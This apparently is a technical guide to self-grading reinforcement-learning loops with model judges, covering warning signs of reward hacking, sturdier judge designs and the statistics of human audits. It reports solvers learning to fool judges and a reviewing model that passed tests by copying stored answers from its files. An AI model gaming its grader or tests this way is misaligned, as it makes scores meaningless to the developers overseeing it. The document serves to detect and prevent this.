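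Raychev and colleagues also found that judges that gave only a verdict usually trained better solvers than judges that reasoned first, even though the reasoning judges scored higher on the fixed test. This is a reason for caution about Wahi's finding that a judge was more accurate when it gave reasons before the score. But the reference model in the story experiment also gave only verdicts and had been trained the same way as the judges that did best, so it may have shared their biases. A follow-up with a different reference model was inconclusive.

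### Warning signs in order of cost

Where an answer key exists, comparing the model's final answers with it gives the best evidence and takes almost no effort. The other checks are indirect, and the table lists them roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, length and layout of answers | The training log | The score climbs faster than practice could explain, or the answers' form changes suddenly |
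| Early and late answers side by side | Someone, or an AI agent, to read them | A phrase or format spreads among high-scoring answers |
| Tasks that nobody can pass | A few specially written tasks | The judge accepts an answer to one |
| The solver's own probabilities | Access to the model and written grading criteria | The measure stops improving while the reward rises |
| A second, stronger judge | Periodic grading of a fixed set of tasks | Its score falls while the training judge's rises |
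| Overall comparison without the criteria | Several strong judges | They prefer an older version of the model |
| Human labels | Skilled people's time | The judge–truth gap widens |

Surface features of a model's answers, such as length, can reveal a problem early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, though the test had only 84 questions. Length can change in either direction. In three of Zhou's Gemma runs, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%, whereas the Qwen model's wrong answers that the judge accepted got shorter. An alarm triggered only by longer answers would have missed the Qwen runs.

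In loops that use majority votes, how quickly the answers come to agree is another signal that takes no extra work to collect. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with correct ones, without a matching gain in accuracy. A developer needs a comparison run to tell what speed is normal.

Comparing answers from different stages of training reveals reward hacking better than reading them one at a time. A single answer that ends by praising itself may look harmless, but the spread of such endings from a few answers to most of them is suspicious. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known weakness, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves or used certain words. The solver learned to exploit it in six of eight settings,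 starting between step 68 and step 478, so no number of steps is safe by default. It found the weakness sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. An AI agent that saw only the tasks, criteria, answers and scores found the start of the problem in all six runs by comparing early answers with late ones. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

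Tasks that nobody can pass honestly are useful because a pass suggests cheating. One of Wahi's test sets accidentally included a case whose stored answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. A reviewing model passed all 47 cases, including that one, because it had found the stored answers in its files and copied them. Without access to the files, it passed 68%. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately. In a self-grading loop, a maths question with no solution could serve the same purpose, since a sound judge should reject any number offered as an answer.

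The fourth check uses the solver's probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues show the solver the grading criteria, have it write ten answers to each question, and then compare how likely it was to write those answers with the criteria and without them. The two probabilities get closer as the solver learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each of their four main runs, this measure closely followed the score from a panel of three strong judges (a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early. The measure needs no other judge, but the evidence for it comes from medical and science questions with detailed criteria.

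### Reading a second judge's score

A stronger judge is affordable if it grades only a sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. If the cheaper judge grades 2,000 answers per step, or 40,000 every 20 steps, having the stronger one grade 300 answers every 20 steps would add about 15% to the cost of judging.

Yang and colleagues look at whether each judge's score rises or falls and ignore the size of the gap between them. If one judge is always 30 points harsher, its curve is 30 points lower but has the same shape, so a constant difference can't make one score fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could also change as the solver's answers change, so they also look at which criteria the cheap judge wrongly credits.

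A fall in the second judge's score is therefore good evidence that the model has learned to please its judge, but a rise is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. In Zhou's Qwen experiment, Qwen3-14B, a larger judge from the same family, would have missed the problem. Its published error rates imply that it accepted about 65% of all answers before training and 80% after, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate would also have risen, by about 5 points. Adding judges helps only partly, because they can accept the same wrong answers. Requiring a judge to commit to its own answer before grading works much better on problems like these.

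A second judge that uses the same grading criteria also can't detect a fault in them. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared a solver trained by their better judge with the original model, strong judges using the criteria preferred the trained model on 86% of medical questions. When the same judges were asked for an overall verdict without the criteria, they preferred the original on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and very little rewarded avoiding mistakes.

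### When there is no answer key

Developers often use a judge because they have no answer key, but they can usually build a small one. Almost any field has some tasks whose answers a program or a reliable record can settle, such as whether a contract's term exceeds a stated limit. If developers keep a few hundred of these out of training and have the same judge grade them in the same way, they can calculate the gap between the judge's scores and the model's actual accuracy each round. The result applies only to tasks of that kind, because a solver could remain honest on questions about contract terms while learning to write persuasive nonsense about legal strategy.

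For the remaining tasks, the developer can plant known wrong answers, made by changing a figure or removing a necessary condition in a sound answer, and check each round whether the judge still rejects them. This tests only the errors the developer thought of, so it can miss those the solver has discovered. The test is better if it also includes real wrong answers from the latest round, once someone has found them.

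Neither method measures the gap for the whole loop. Measuring that requires human labels on a random sample of current answers. Until those labels arrive, the developer should treat a rising pass rate as unexplained and save every version of the model. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the best version came from around step 200, and the version from step 600 scored more than 20 points lower.

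## Building a judge that is harder to fool

When a solver has learned to fool its judge, the developer can go back to an earlier version of the solver, but training it with the same judge would probably cause the same problem, so the judge has to change too. The developer can use more judges or larger ones, have the judge solve each task before grading it, look for ways to exploit the grading criteria before training on them, or retrain the judge as the solver improves.

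### More judges and larger ones

Zhou tested whether a larger judge or a panel of judges would reject the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B wrote after two rounds of training on its own grades. Qwen3-14B, more than three times as large, accepted 77% of them. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three did, accepted 55% in one run and 65% on average over three runs, up from 44% before training. In the 55% run, the Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two made almost no difference.

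Training the solver against the panel did not help either. When the solver was rewarded only for answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. The solver had therefore learned to write errors that convince judges beyond the three on the panel.

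Zhou explains this with a simple model in which some wrong answers look more plausible than others, and every judge is more likely to accept the plausible ones. The table shows three such judges, with invented acceptance rates. Apart from this shared tendency, their verdicts are independent.

| How the wrong answer looks | One judge accepts | At least two of three accept | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
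| Weak | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Reasonable | 60% | 65% | 22% |
| Convincing | 95% | 99% | 86% |

As training moves the solver's wrong answers down the table, the acceptance rate rises in every column. Requiring a unanimous vote makes the rate lower at first, but the panel's rate still approaches 100% as each judge's does. The same is true of any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer never counts against it.

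The argument depends on all the judges responding to the same thing. A panel is safer if one member rejects convincing errors for a different reason, for example because it runs the program it is grading. Ordinary panels also have some value before the solver has trained against them. A three-judge panel accepted 16% of the wrong programs written by an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, while its strictest member accepted 26%. That is a real improvement, but it takes three times as many verdicts, and the panel's rate is still 2.4 times the rate expected from independent judges. A panel is therefore more useful for screening a batch of answers once than for supplying the reward in training.

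### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to work out the answer itself is not enough to stop it from accepting wrong ones. In one test, Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to recompute each solution and reject any it was uncertain about, but the model still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. After reading the proposed answer, the judge tended to arrive at the same one.

In commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's, and it accepts the solver's answer only if the two match. With the same model as judge, and the solver's answer still in view, the false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. The test used only 128 questions, so 0.012 corresponds to accepting about one wrong answer, but chance can't explain a drop of that size. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the rate was 0.035.

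Blind solving goes further by hiding the solver's answer until the judge has finished its own solution. With this method, Qwen3-4B accepted 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones across all 1,319 test questions.

These rates are low because the judge can accept a wrong answer only by producing the same wrong answer itself. It can't do that more often than it gets the problem wrong, so

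false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy is for the tasks that the solver got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could work through them, which puts the ceiling at 7%. The measured rate was lower still because the judge's mistakes usually differed from the solver's.

Developers can also use the formula to test whether a judge solves each task independently. They measure how often it solves the tasks without seeing anyone else's answer, then compare its false-positive rate with the ceiling. The judge that Zhou told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 71.9% against a ceiling of 7%, so its solutions can't have been independent of the answers it was grading.

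Blind solving also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the blind-solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. Blind solving also prevented the inflation in all three runs with a Gemma solver. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, but even training on correct labels had raised it by only 3 points in this set-up.

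Zhou's main experiment was unusually favourable to the method because the solver had to answer without working through the problem. A judge with 93% accuracy was therefore grading a solver with 20%, and few loops have such a large gap. If the judge solves only 40% of the tasks, the ceiling on the share of wrong answers it accepts rises to 60%. The actual share depends on how often the judge and solver make the same mistake. At the 60% overlap that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, the judge would accept 36% of wrong answers (0.6 × 0.6). The overlap should be smaller when there are no options to choose from, but it may be larger when a model grades its own answers than when the judge and solver are separate models.

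The method also gives up much of the generator–verifier gap, the advantage that made a model judge attractive. In the RLSR experiments, GPT-4o usefully graded a solver that was better than it at integrals. A judge that accepts only answers that match its own would reject every correct answer it couldn't find itself, so the solver would have little chance of learning to surpass it.

Making a weak judge commit to its own solution first can make it worse. In Zhou's best-of-16 programming test, doing this with Qwen3-1.7B increased the gap between its pass rate and the share of chosen programs that worked, from 59 points to 64. Most of its own solutions were wrong, so it was comparing good programs with bad ones. For Qwen3-8B, the gap shrank from 38 points to 23. Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B, so a larger judge may not close the remaining gap.

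Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the task. A script can check whether two numbers match, but two correct programs can look entirely different, so the judge still has to assess whether they do the same thing. Zhou's guarantee covers only answers that allow an exact match. He suggests that for other tasks a judge could commit to grading criteria or software tests instead, but he has not tried this.

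Each verdict now takes more computation because the judge writes a full solution. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and the blind solver up to 2,048. For programming problems, Zhou allowed 24,576 tokens for the solution alone. Setting the limit too low makes the judge stricter, because an unfinished solution counts as a rejection. Blind solving can take less computation than ordinary judging when the model being graded attempts each task several times, because the judge can grade all the attempts against one solution.

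### Attacking the criteria before training on them

Judges usually grade work such as a clinical report or advice to a patient against a rubric, because they can't grade it by matching it to a reference answer. A rubric is a weighted list of things an answer should include and errors it should avoid. In a complete loop, a model writes both the task and the rubric, and the solver can then learn to meet the wording of the criteria without giving a useful answer.

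Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, search for weaknesses in each rubric before the solver trains on it:

1. A model writes a deliberately useless answer that still meets as many of the criteria as it can. It also makes an honest attempt at the task, with the rubric hidden from it.
2. The judge scores both answers. If the honest one leads by at least 0.20, where 1 is full marks, the task goes into training.
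3. If not, the model proposes new criteria. A criterion that adds points survives only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one doesn't. A criterion that deducts points survives only if the reverse is true.
4. The model rewrites the task and rubric, then attacks them again. The new version replaces the old one only if the useless answer does less well against the honest one than before.

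The task gets at most two repairs and then enters training, even if the attack still succeeds. Another step uses the successful attacks to revise the instructions for writing future tasks and rubrics, while training changes only the solver's weights.

Nearly 99% of the unrepaired rubrics were open to attack. One task asked how to weigh stroke prevention against bleeding in an 82-year-old who had fallen several times. The original rubric missed two errors: a miscounted stroke-risk score and an unjustified reduction in drug dose. After the repair added criteria for both, the reward for the solver's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

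The team tested its solvers on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical tasks with rubrics written by physicians. A 9-billion-parameter solver scored 53.3%, compared with 42.4% for one trained on tasks and rubrics from a fixed set of instructions. A 27-billion-parameter solver beat its counterpart by 12.4 points. It also beat its counterpart by 5.3 points on finance and law tasks, although its training had aimed only at medicine.

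The attacks accounted for only 2.7 points of the smaller solver's 10.9-point gain. Revising the instructions for tasks and rubrics during training, without any attacks, raised its score to 50.6%. The overall gain was also uneven, at 39.1 points on writing tasks such as discharge summaries and only half a point each on consultation and research. A language model did the grading, but it used the physicians' rubrics, which the loop could not change.

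Dai and colleagues also collected 12,147 cases in which the solver answer with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring answer when a model compared the two without the rubric. A language model then sorted the cases by cause.

| Fault | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalises | About a third |
| Loose wording that allows more than one reading | 29% |
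| A criterion that is wrong, out of date or too narrow about acceptable answers | 14% |
| Invented citations | 10% in the medical runs, 2% or less elsewhere |
| A missing requirement for useful content | 1% or less |
| A faulty repair | Roughly a sixth, by subtraction |

The most common fault varied by field: loose wording in medicine, unpenalised errors in finance and law, and faulty criteria in a set of scientific and business reports. Because models made both the comparisons and the classifications, the exact shares are less reliable than the contrast between the first row and the fifth. Rubrics rarely required too little, but they often lacked penalties for false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues' criteria had the same imbalance, with about 90% of the weight given for including content.

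The repairs may not correct that imbalance. About four fifths of the criteria they added gave points for content. Some of these can still catch an error, for example by requiring the correct risk score, but a person reviewing a sample of rubrics should first check how many points a confident, false answer would lose.

The repaired rubrics were better but still vulnerable. On tasks where the loop adopted a rewrite, the useless answer's average lead over the honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the honest answer was ahead on only a third of those tasks. In a later check during training, the attacker found a new weakness in 247 of 293 repaired rubrics. This method also can't find some errors. If the honest and useless answers contain the same mistake, no criterion about it can separate them, and if only the honest answer contains it, a repair could reward the mistake. Using a different model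 to write the honest answer should reduce the overlap in mistakes, though related mistakes would remain.

The attack adds several answers and gradings per task, but these are produced only once, however many answers the solver later writes. It also doesn't require a stronger model. When a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter model did everything except the solver's job, the gain over the comparable baseline was 10.3 points.

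### Retraining the judge alongside the solver

As the solver improves, a frozen judge may become unable to tell good answers from very good ones. A better rubric doesn't help at that point, so *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrains the judge in every round, along with the task writer and the solver.

Their judge is a reward model. Training it on its own verdicts would reinforce its errors, so the researchers trained it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In the first kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the task writer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains on answering. In the second, the task writer splits the task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the task writer combines the results. The combined answer ranks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

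Judge training then minimises

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the judge scores the supposedly better answer much higher.

Chu and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical loop with a frozen judge, using 4-billion-parameter models for the task writer and solver. The two loops performed similarly for three rounds, after which the one with the frozen judge levelled off and the other kept improving through round ten.

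| Benchmarks | Frozen judge | Retrained judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 52.72 | 54.38 | 1.66 |
| Open-ended tasks | 16.37 | 20.81 | 4.44 |

The first row shows a smaller difference but is stronger evidence, because language models grade the open-ended benchmarks and may share the judge's preferences. Chu and colleagues attribute the plateau to a limit on what the frozen judge can distinguish. Their graphs end at each version's best result, so they don't show whether the solver with the frozen judge later got worse, as it might have if it had learned to score well with that judge without giving better answers.

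The training pairs were not always ranked correctly. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside judge, preferred the solver's answer to the task writer's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It preferred the combined answer to the single attempt only 21% of the time in round one and less than half the time until round four, then 70% to 80% of the time. In the first three rounds, most pairs that ranked the combined answer above the single attempt therefore probably taught the judge the wrong order, and retraining gave no visible benefit. A developer could check a sample of each kind of pair and leave out any kind that fails.

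J-Zero's title describes it as learning from "zero data", but the judge began as an existing reward model, so its initial grading standard came from outside the loop. The researchers also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop. No one has tested whether a judge could improve this way from a weaker start, or with solvers larger than 8 billion parameters.

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ceiling by using no judge. One model writes a question and a hint, the solver answers with and without the hint, and training favours the answer written with it. This removes the judge's biases but relies on hints making answers better. The method measures how much a hint changes the solver's predictions, but a misleading hint can change them too. In J-Zero's comparison, *G-Zero* improved the 4-billion-parameter model's average open-ended score by 1.3 points, while J-Zero improved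 it by 11.2.

### When a retrained judge grows lenient

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early attempt to improve a self-grading model's judgment, provides the clearest evidence that retraining can loosen a judge's standards. Llama-3-8B answered each prompt seven times and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, it took the answer whose grades varied most and compared those gradings with one another to decide which was more accurate. The gradings it judged best and worst became a preference pair for training it to grade.

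The model did become better at answering, at least according to GPT-4. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, compared with 35.5% for a version that did not train its judging. But the model also came to prefer whichever grading gave the higher score, choosing it 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge became more generous too, as its average grade for answers from the same original, untrained model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

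A measure of the model's preference for the grading that came first also rose, from 48% to 88% when both gradings gave the same score. The team trained the model's judging for only two of the four rounds, and its agreement with human rankings improved early on, but the improvement did not last.

If grades rise while the order of the answers stays the same, the average score cannot show progress, and any fixed pass mark becomes easier to reach. Grades near the top of the scale also leave less room to separate good answers from better ones. J-Zero's training method allows a similar drift because its loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 1 to every raw score would leave the loss unchanged, so a judge can learn the right order while its scores rise or fall overall.

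Pu and colleagues likewise warn that graders can become more permissive without any gain in capability, citing *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The grader in that paper evolves to agree with ten reference items, and the researchers audit it against separate material that it never reads. The separate material matters because a grader that matched the labels on ten randomly chosen items perfectly could still plausibly be wrong on a quarter of all cases.

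*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, supports updating the judge to keep up with the solver's new kinds of answers, but warns that the two may converge on a less visible form of reward hacking. Developers therefore face a dilemma, because a frozen judge can fall behind the solver, but a retrained judge is no longer a fixed standard for measuring it.

### Rescoring old answers with the new judge

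The developer can keep scores comparable by saving the solver's answers and grading them again whenever the judge changes. Suppose the log shows that the judge accepted 60% of answers in round 3 and 80% in round 4, but the judge also changed between the two. Grading both sets of answers with both judges might give:

| | Answers from round 3 | Answers from round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from round 3 | 60% | 64% |
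| Judge from round 4 | 75% | 80% |

The new judge accepts 75% of the old answers, so 15 of the 20 points come from the change of judge. The other 5 points are the new judge's estimate of the solver's progress. Neither judge's figure shows how many answers are correct, and the old judge may have been too strict. Pu and colleagues point out that rescoring makes scores comparable, but the new criteria still need validation. To validate them, the developer has to run both judges on a fixed set of answers with human labels or another outside check.

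*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) builds rescoring into a system that improves AI agents by rewriting their code. The judge stays fixed for a period while the system tests possible replacements against outside labels. If a replacement does better, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, then rescores saved work when it needs that work again. The agents don't have to repeat their tasks, so the main extra computation is running the new judge.

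The judge also changes less often as the search goes on. If each opportunity to change comes after twice as many gradings as the last, rescoring everything each time adds at most twice the number of original gradings. A run with 10,000 gradings would need at most 20,000 extra ones. In practice it needs fewer, because the system never returns to some of the old work.

On software tasks, the system used ordinary tests and a code reviewer that changed over time. Its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without the reviewer. These scores come from the tests, so a lenient judge can't explain the gain. However, the gain is better evidence for adding a reviewer than for replacing one.

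Iacob and colleagues also used rescoring to make judges stricter. When a new reviewer of scientific papers replaced an old one, the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted became test cases, and later candidates for reviewer earned credit for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and machine-written papers. Some of the accepted papers may have been good, so this method could make reviewers too strict. To guard against this, the system also scored candidates on papers with known decisions.

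Deleting old scores is less effective in a loop that trains a model's weights, because the solver has already learned from them. If rescoring shows that the old judge rewarded a fault, the developer has to train the fault out or return to a version of the solver from before it appeared. This is another reason to save the solver's weights as well as its answers in every round.

### Which design suits which task

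| Task | Design to try first | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers that a program can match, on tasks the judge usually solves | Blind solving | One full solution per task | Correct answers that the judge can't find count as wrong |
| Short answers on tasks the judge usually fails | An outside check, or leaving the tasks out | Building the check, or a narrower range of training | Whatever the check doesn't cover |
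| Programs | Software tests, or a strong judge that writes its own solution first | Writing tests, or long solutions | Untested cases, or wrong programs that resemble the judge's own |
| Reports, advice and other open-ended writing, for a few rounds | A frozen judge with rubrics that have been through attack and repair | Several extra answers and gradings per task | Mistakes common to the models that wrote and tested the rubric |
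| Open-ended writing, for many rounds | A retrained judge, with old answers rescored | New judge training, repeated grading and a fixed labelled set | Faults in the training pairs, and errors outside the labelled set |
| A single screening of finished answers | A panel of judges from different makers | Several verdicts per answer | Errors that convince every judge |

A developer should measure how often the judge solves the tasks before choosing between the first two rows, and measure again as the task writer makes the tasks harder. A judge that solved 93% of the tasks in round one might solve half of them by round five. Its ceiling on false positives would then rise from 7% to 50%, even though the judge had not changed.

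Many tasks need more than one judge design. A market report, for example, contains figures that a judge can calculate without seeing the model's answer and recommendations that it can only grade against a rubric. Scoring the two parts separately keeps good writing from making up for a wrong number.

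## Designing the human audit

A developer can check a loop's verdicts with a human audit, whichever judge the loop uses. People mark a planned sample of the loop's records right or wrong, and the developer uses their marks to estimate the error rate across all the records. How the developer picks the sample matters as much as its size.

### Drawing the sample

As when vetting tasks, the developer samples at random from the records that remain after all filtering, without regard to the judge's score. In reinforcement learning, those records include both accepted and rejected answers, so one sample lets the developer measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. If a loop trains only on accepted answers, the sample shows what share of them are correct. To find out how many correct answers the judge rejected, the developer must then take a second sample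 from the rejected answers.

Reviewers find more mistakes per hour when they check only suspicious records, but pooling those records with a random sample inflates the estimated error rate. Suppose 1,600 of 8,000 records have some warning sign and half of those are wrong, compared with a tenth of the other 6,400. Overall, 18% of the records are wrong, so a random sample of 200 should contain about 36 wrong ones. If the developer adds 200 suspicious records, about 100 of them will be wrong. Pooling the two samples gives about 136 wrong out of 400, or 34%, nearly twice the true rate.

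The developer can include the extra labels in the estimate by weighting each group by its share of the full dataset. The two samples together contain 240 suspicious records, half of them wrong, and 160 ordinary ones, a tenth of them wrong. The weighted error rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, which is 18% again. This works only if the developer defined the suspicious group beforehand and sampled it at random. Records that a reviewer picked because they looked odd may reveal a new kind of mistake, but they don't belong in the estimate.

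Dividing the records into groups can also make an estimate worse. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated thousands of audits with 200 labels each. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 percentage points. The typical error with grouping was 2.5 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size, but 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

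Answers to the same task tend to be right or wrong together, so labeling several of them can make an audit's sample seem larger than it is. If a reviewer labels eight answers to each of 50 tasks, and correctness within a task has a correlation of 0.5, the 400 labels are worth only about 89 independent ones, by the formula Kohli applied to panels of judges. Labeling one answer from each of 400 tasks avoids the problem.

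Reviewers should also record separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is in the expected format. In *A-RSI*, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 questions, chosen without looking at the results, to compare models before and after training. One model, MiMo, seemed to gain 13.9 points under the original answer matching, but gained 1.3 points after a correction for format.

A fresh sample each round measures the current training data, but it can't show which abilities the solver has lost. To detect those losses, the developer needs to repeat a fixed set of holdout tasks every round. *Phantom Gains* (2026) followed a model through three rounds of training on its own majority votes. Between the first and third rounds, mean accuracy on a set of moderately hard questions rose only from 58.6% to 59.0%. But the number of questions on which the model had become worse than the original rose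 from 33 to 88, while the number it had learned rose from 57 to 145.

### How many labels

For a random sample, the number of labels depends on the margin of error the developer will accept:

labels = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / margin²

The number of labels needed is 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m², where a is the share of correct answers, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Since a is unknown, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest result. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.16, which rounds up to 385 labels.

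| Margin either way | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 |
| 5 points | 385 |
| 3 points | 1,068 |
| 1 point | 9,604 |

The number of human labels an audit needs hardly depends on how many records are in the round. For a 5-point margin of error, a round with 8,000 records needs 367 labels, and a round with a million needs 385. Comparing two rounds takes more labels because both estimates are uncertain. To measure a change in accuracy to within 5 points, the developer needs up to 769 labels in each round.

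Rare but serious faults, such as dangerous medical advice, require a different calculation. If 1% of records had the fault, the chance of finding none in 300 random records would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 300 are clean, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When a sample has no faults, dividing 3 by the number of records gives this upper limit approximately. A single fault among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

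Reviewers won't be able to judge some records. If they mark 270 of 385 answers correct, 95 wrong and 20 undecided, the share correct in the sample is between 70% and 75%, depending on how many of the undecided answers are correct. The developer should report both figures and widen the range by the sampling margin at each end. Reviewers also make mistakes on records they feel sure about, and a larger sample doesn't remove those errors.

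### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A judge's pass rate covers every record at almost no cost, so developers would like to convert it into the true share of correct answers. The conversion uses the judge's sensitivity, which is its true-positive rate, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. In these terms, the earlier formula for the pass rate is

pass rate = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

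Solving for a gives

a = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a dashboard shows a pass rate of 80%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95. If its specificity is 0.60, the share of answers that are correct is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), which is 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. If its specificity is 0.30, the share is 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%, so most of the answers are wrong even though the dashboard still shows 80%.

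The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled answers, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that allows for this. Its width depends on the variance

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + a² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

where p is the pass rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge has graded n answers, and people have labelled m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones. Each term in the top line is the uncertainty of one measured rate. Grading more answers shrinks only the pass-rate term, so a judge that runs on a million records still leaves the uncertainty that comes from the human labels.

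The denominator has the largest effect. It is small when the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at similar rates, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues first add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, so that estimates from small samples don't look too certain. They then multiply the square root of the variance by 1.96 to get the interval.

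In the dashboard example, suppose the judge has graded 8,000 answers and people have labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. If the judge's specificity is 0.60, the 95% interval runs from 66% to 82%. If it is 0.30, the interval runs from 19% to 64%, which is too wide to be much use. If the same people had labelled 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin of error would have been 6 or 7 points in either case.

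### Why old labels expire

The correction is attractive because a developer might label answers once and reuse the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity in every round. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected result stays accurate when the solver's accuracy changes, provided those two rates stay the same. Training on the judge's verdicts can change them.

In Zhou's experiment with Qwen3-4B, the judge's specificity fell from 0.35 to 0.09 after two rounds of training. A developer who then corrected the pass rate using the judge's rates from before training would estimate an accuracy of 86%, but the true figure was about 20%.

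Fresh labels would have corrected the rates, but the formula still would not have been useful. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one had fallen from 0.31 to 0.06, so a one-point error in the pass rate now moved the estimate by 17 points.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also differ between two models in the same test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which a Mistral judge marked answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 for answers from a Qwen model and 0.09 for those from a Gemma model, and the Gemma value was too uncertain to rule out zero. In one biology comparison, using the same rates for both models made the more accurate one look worse, and the confidence interval did not reveal the mistake. Each round of training in effect produces a new solver, so a developer who uses the same rates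 to compare rounds 3 and 4 risks the same mistake.

An impossible accuracy estimate means that the sensitivity, the specificity or both are out of date. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, a pass rate of 97% converts to an accuracy of 104%. A believable estimate doesn't prove that the rates still hold, since 86% looked believable too.

### What a judge adds to fresh labels

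If each round needs new labels anyway, the judge's verdicts can still sharpen the estimate. Prediction-powered inference is a way of combining a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for everything else:

estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (pass rate on all records − pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 385 of 8,000 records and mark 72% correct. The judge accepted 81% of those 385 but 80% of all the records. The sample therefore contains slightly too many answers that the judge accepts, and probably slightly too many correct ones. Setting λ = 1 lowers the estimate by the full point, to 71%, while λ = 0 leaves it at 72% because the judge's verdicts are not used. In a tuned version of the method, λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the human labels.

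Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method gives a more precise estimate than the pass-rate correction when the labelled records are a random sample of all the records. Their formulas give the following numbers of labels needed for a 5-point margin with the two judges from the dashboard example, assuming each judge grades a very large number of records.

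| Method | Specificity 0.60, 73% correct | Specificity 0.30, 40% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 305 | 369 |
| Pass-rate correction | 508 | 3,565 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 216 | 431 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 191 | 335 |

With labels from a fresh random sample, the pass-rate correction is worse than having no judge. The tuned method saves 37% of the labels with the better judge and 9% with the worse one, but it depends on a random sample of the current round. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that prediction-powered estimates become biased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the rest.

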